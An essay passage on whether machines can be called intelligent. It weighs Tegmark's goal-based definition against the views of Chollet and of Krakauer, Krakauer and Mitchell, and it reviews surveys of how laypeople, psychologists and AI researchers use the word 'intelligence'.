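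However, the same evidence may not support the same conclusion about a person and a machine. If a stranger proves a hard theorem, we can infer that she could also learn a new card game, because abilities tend to go together in people. In the spring of 2026, that inference would have failed for the leading models. Chen and his co-authors can reply that they rely on a wide range of achievements rather than any single one, and this reply has become stronger since they wrote. Still, we have to observe the breadth of a machine's abilities directly, while we can infer much of a person's from a small sample.

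They also answer the objection that language models have no bodies. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and a synthetic voice, and his physical limits didn't make him any less intelligent. This example counters the view that intelligence requires moving about and handling things. But Hawking was alive, so it doesn't counter Jaeger's objection, which is about whether a system produces and maintains itself.

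In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell distinguish intelligence from having many capabilities. They accept that language models may be gaining many new capabilities as they grow, but they use "intelligence" to mean the ability to solve problems with ever fewer resources and in less time, which they sum up as "less is more". A person who has grasped one good idea can often use it to solve a hundred problems that once looked unrelated. A system that needs a separate capability for each problem may get all the answers right and still have very little intelligence in this sense.

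This is close to Chollet's view, and it is a better objection to the goal definition than any appeal to cells, because a machine could meet the standard. It is unclear how well the proofs of 2026 meet it. A proof of 250,000 pages looks inefficient, and Marcus calls it "hardly elegant", but a proof's length doesn't measure the effort of finding it. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, and Alpöge and Claude took months. But Claude learned from far more mathematics than any person could read in a lifetime. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. Whether Claude was efficient depends on whether we count all that reading as part of its effort, and whether we count the centuries of work that human mathematicians also inherited as part of theirs.

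Later mathematics will provide some better evidence. When Marcus wrote, two days after the announcement, nobody had yet drawn general lessons from the proof. If people or machines find a few ideas in those 17 million lines that shorten the argument and solve other problems as well, the system that produced the proof will have found the kind of thing Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell are asking for. If the proof turns out to be a vast number of separate cases with nothing in common, it will look more like capability without much intelligence, at least by their definition. By Tegmark's definition, it would be a great achievement either way.

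## Surveys of what people mean by intelligence

Chollet, Krakauer and Mitchell all object to calling a system intelligent merely because it succeeds, whereas Tegmark expects the owner of the dinner robot to call it intelligent for that reason. Surveys can show whose use of the word is closer to other people's, although most did not ask directly about the goal definition.

### Describing an intelligent person

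The psychologist Robert Sternberg described three experiments in *People's Conceptions of Intelligence* (1980), an early report of a study that he and his colleagues published in 1981. In the first, people studying in a college library, entering a supermarket or waiting for trains listed behaviours typical of intelligence, academic intelligence, everyday intelligence or unintelligence. In the second, experts and members of the public rated these behaviours. In the third, members of the public read descriptions of invented people and rated how intelligent they were.

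Experts and laypeople had quite similar ideas of what an intelligent person is like, and people used this idea to judge others. Laypeople who described their own behaviour as close to the ideal also tended to do better on an IQ test, so the ordinary idea of intelligence is somewhat related to what psychologists measure.

American conceptions of intelligence included practical problem solving, which fits the goal definition well. But conceptions vary between cultures. *On Human Intelligence*, a review of this research, reports that in 1997 Yang and Sternberg found five factors in Taiwanese conceptions of intelligence, including a general cognitive factor, understanding other people, understanding oneself and intellectual self-effacement. Self-effacement is hard to see as an ability to accomplish anything, unless the goal is to get on with others.

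These studies can't show whether people think intelligence requires life or consciousness. Everyone in the supermarket was describing human beings, who are all alive and nearly always conscious when they do something clever, so nobody would have thought to list being alive as a trait of an intelligent person.

*Survey of Expert Opinion on Intelligence and Aptitude Testing* (Snyderman and Rothman, 1987) reports the results of a questionnaire sent to 1,020 psychologists and education specialists in 1984. Of the 661 who completed it, 53 per cent agreed that there was a consensus about which behaviours count as intelligent. Respondents also ticked the elements of intelligence they considered important on a list of 13. Of those who answered this question, 99 per cent chose abstract thinking or reasoning, 98 per cent problem solving, 96 per cent the capacity to acquire knowledge and 77 per cent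 adaptation to one's environment. Only 24 per cent chose "goal-directedness".

That last figure counts less against the goal definition than it seems to, because being directed towards goals is different from being able to reach them. Someone can want to become a concert pianist and practise every day but have no talent. The experts rated "achievement motivation" equally low, so they may have read both items as being about drive. Their almost unanimous support for problem solving is better evidence of what they thought about ability.

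### Seventy-one definitions

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered 18 definitions from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. The table shows how many mention goals, learning or adaptation. "Goals" includes ends and objectives, and "learning" includes acquiring knowledge and improving with experience. A few definitions are borderline, so another reader's counts might differ by one or two.

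| Source of definition | Total | Goals | Learning | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries and groups | 18 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| Psychologists | 35 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| AI researchers | 18 | 10 | 3 | 4 |

All 18 definitions in the first row mention learning or adaptation, and none mentions goals. Goals are common only in AI researchers' definitions, ten of which mention them, including Legg and Hutter's own, McCarthy's and Goertzel's. Tegmark's wording therefore belongs to a tradition in AI, while dictionary definitions are closer to Chollet's.

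Legg and Hutter nevertheless thought that most of the definitions were related. They picked out three common features: intelligence belongs to an agent interacting with an environment, it concerns the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these into the definition behind their formula. They said learning and understanding were implicit in it, because an agent needs them to succeed in a wide range of environments.

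This is a reasonable interpretation, since adapting "effectively" or solving a problem implies that something counts as success. But only 14 of the 71 definitions mention goals, so Legg and Hutter had to read them into most of the others. Someone who began with the dictionaries could just as easily make learning the central idea and treat success at goals as its usual result. The two approaches would lead to different conclusions about the injured doctor who can still diagnose diseases but can't learn new ones.

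The collection gives little support to a biology-only definition. None of the dictionary definitions mentions organisms or brains. Among the psychologists, Bingham wrote of "the ability of an organism to solve new problems", Peterson called intelligence a biological mechanism, and Drever required the individual to be aware, "however dimly", of how its behaviour relates to an objective. Most of the others left out life and awareness, perhaps because they took both for granted. These omissions do not show whether the psychologists or the dictionary editors would call a machine intelligent.

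We also can't treat the collection as a poll, because dictionaries copy from one another and a statement signed by 52 experts counts the same as a remark by one person.

### Asking AI researchers

Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis asked people whether they agreed with other people's definitions of intelligence. This has an advantage over a list of elements, because someone may think that achieving goals is relevant to intelligence and still reject a definition that mentions nothing else. But the survey was open to anybody. In *Research survey "Defining (machine) Intelligence"*, Lewis asked readers to pass the invitation to "any homo sapiens" who might be interested, joking that human bias kept AIs from taking part. The results therefore reflect the views of people who cared enough to answer, and we can't infer from them what proportion of AI researchers accepts a given definition.

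*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey with 303 complete responses, collected between November 2024 and January 2025. The respondents were recruited through social media and mailing lists and worked in language processing, machine learning, neuroscience and other fields, mostly at universities in Europe and North America. They ticked the criteria relevant to their use of the word "intelligence", and then the ones they thought current language models lacked.

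| Criterion | Relevant to intelligence (%) | Lacking in language models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 86 | 54 |
| Adaptability | 83 | 55 |
| Reasoning | 83 | 59 |
| Knowledge acquisition | 79 | 44 |
| Problem solving | 74 | 32 |
| Understanding | 57 | 36 |
| Goal achievement | 55 | 32 |
| Consciousness | 35 | 63 |
| Embodiment | 23 | 53 |

Goal achievement did better here than goal-directedness had among the testing experts, but it came well below generalisation, partly because of the survey's wording. The survey described goal achievement as accomplishing defined objectives and optimising for specific tasks, which sounds like a chess program, and generalisation as handling new types of data and situations. Tegmark's general intelligence needs both. Still, respondents who put generalisation first and goals much lower probably wouldn't accept success at achieving goals as a full account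 of intelligence.

Most respondents did not tick consciousness, and fewer than a quarter ticked embodiment. So for most of these researchers, the meaning of "intelligence" doesn't seem to depend on experience or a body. Those who ticked consciousness or embodiment may not have thought them essential either, because the question was about relevance. One respondent described a "weak intelligence" that needs some abstract reasoning but no consciousness. Another deliberately considered only "carbon based life-forms", because looser ideas of consciousness seemed too hard to define.

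The list of criteria did not include being alive, although several people added it themselves. A separate question, which asked respondents which of several things they considered intelligent, gives a better idea of its importance. Nearly everyone chose human adults. Cats and ants were each chosen by more respondents than any artificial system, and chatbots based on language models ranked between ants and amoebas.

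The survey asked researchers whether each thing is intelligent, not how intelligent it is, so the results don't show that they think an ant is cleverer than a chatbot. Still, the higher share for ants fits poorly with the goal definition as a description of how the word is used, since language models could already accomplish many goals that ants can't. Respondents may have unfairly favored living things, or they may have been impressed by how an ant copes with a changing world. Being alive was not enough, though, since fewer respondents chose amoebas than ants. Slightly fewer chose language models that act as agents than chose ordinary chatbots, although agents are better at carrying out a goal over many steps.

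Only 29 per cent agreed that current language models were intelligent, and 40 per cent thought future systems based on similar technology would be. Senior researchers were the most sceptical, with about 23 per cent agreeing, compared with 56 per cent of students. The answers about current systems are now mainly of historical interest, because they concerned the models of 2024. Someone who called those models unintelligent because they reasoned badly might judge the systems that produced the proofs of 2026 differently under the same definition.

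### Whether people ascribe thought and feeling together

Tegmark defines intelligence and consciousness separately, which would go against ordinary usage if people could not think of a machine as intelligent without also thinking of it as conscious. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, tested how closely people connect the two. In the summer of 2024, they asked 410 American adults to rate, from 1 to 100, how capable ChatGPT was of each of 20 mental states. Ten of these concerned intelligence (such as planning, reasoning and knowing) and ten concerned experience (such as fear, pleasure and hope).

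The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. The ratings formed two clusters, so someone who gave ChatGPT a high score for memory was likely to give it a high score for knowing, but not necessarily for happiness. On a separate question about conscious experience, 43 per cent of participants chose the lowest possible score and half gave 6 or less. These scores were closely related to the ratings for experience and less closely to those for intelligence.

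The participants also answered questions such as whether Colombia or Germany has more people, and could change their answers after seeing what they thought was ChatGPT's choice. Colombatto and colleagues actually showed them an earlier participant's choice, to control the advice. People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took its advice more often, while people who credited it with more experience took it slightly less often. The two ratings are therefore unlikely to reflect a single general impression of ChatGPT.

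Anyone who says that the ordinary meaning of "intelligent" excludes machines has to explain why so many people call ChatGPT intelligent when asked directly. A sceptic could answer that they use the word only loosely, as when they call a lock clever. The advice task doesn't rule this out, because people also rely on thermometers without considering them intelligent.

*Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (Stone, 2025) reports ratings by 529 people, in which ChatGPT came above infants, animals and robots for thinking, though not above adults. For experience, it came below all of them except robots. The raters did not reserve thinking for living things, or even favor living things, as Højer's researchers favored ants. But the two studies asked different questions, so we can't tell how far researchers and the public disagree.

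According to *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), people generally perceive less mind in AI systems than in biological ones. This is compatible with Stone's result if much of the difference concerns the capacity to feel. The paper also mentions a study in which people attributed greater emotional capacity, but not greater cognitive capacity, to social robots than to robots built for economic tasks.

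What a chatbot writes can also affect the two judgements differently. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) cites experiments by Kang and colleagues in which people thought an AI more conscious if it reflected on its own thinking or expressed emotions, while displays of knowledge went with lower ratings for consciousness. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) suggests that a very high or alien level of intelligence may have made the chatbots seem less human.

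People's opinions about AI may not be settled. Stone found that describing a language model in human or computational terms in a news story made no difference to the ratings, but *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) found that presentation can matter. One survey found that 33 per cent of people ruled out consciousness in ChatGPT; 13 months later, Colombatto and colleagues found that 43 per cent did.

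There is less evidence about understanding. The study by Colombatto and colleagues did not include it among its 20 mental states, though it did include "knowing", which was grouped with intelligence. In the survey by Højer and colleagues, 63 per cent of researchers said that language models lacked consciousness and 36 per cent said that they lacked understanding. So at least 27 per cent denied them consciousness without denying them understanding, a combination that Searle would reject. But an unticked box is only weak evidence that a respondent thinks language models understand, since nearly half the respondents also did not tick embodiment as something that ChatGPT lacks, even though it has no body.

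### What usage can't decide

The goal definition partly matches ordinary usage. Like Tegmark, most people seem willing to call a machine intelligent without supposing that it feels anything. The definition fits less well where it equates intelligence with success at goals, because dictionaries emphasise learning and researchers emphasise generalisation.

But Tegmark stipulated his meaning, so it isn't a mistake for it to differ from ordinary usage. Physicists likewise aren't mistaken when they say that a person holding a heavy suitcase motionless does no work on it. The surveys are evidence only against the claim that he is reporting what everybody already means.

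Surveys can't settle what intelligence is. Sternberg (2012), in *The Concept of intelligence*, distinguishes people's conceptions of intelligence from intelligence itself, and says nobody knows for certain what that is. If intelligence has a hidden nature, as water does, most people could be wrong about it.
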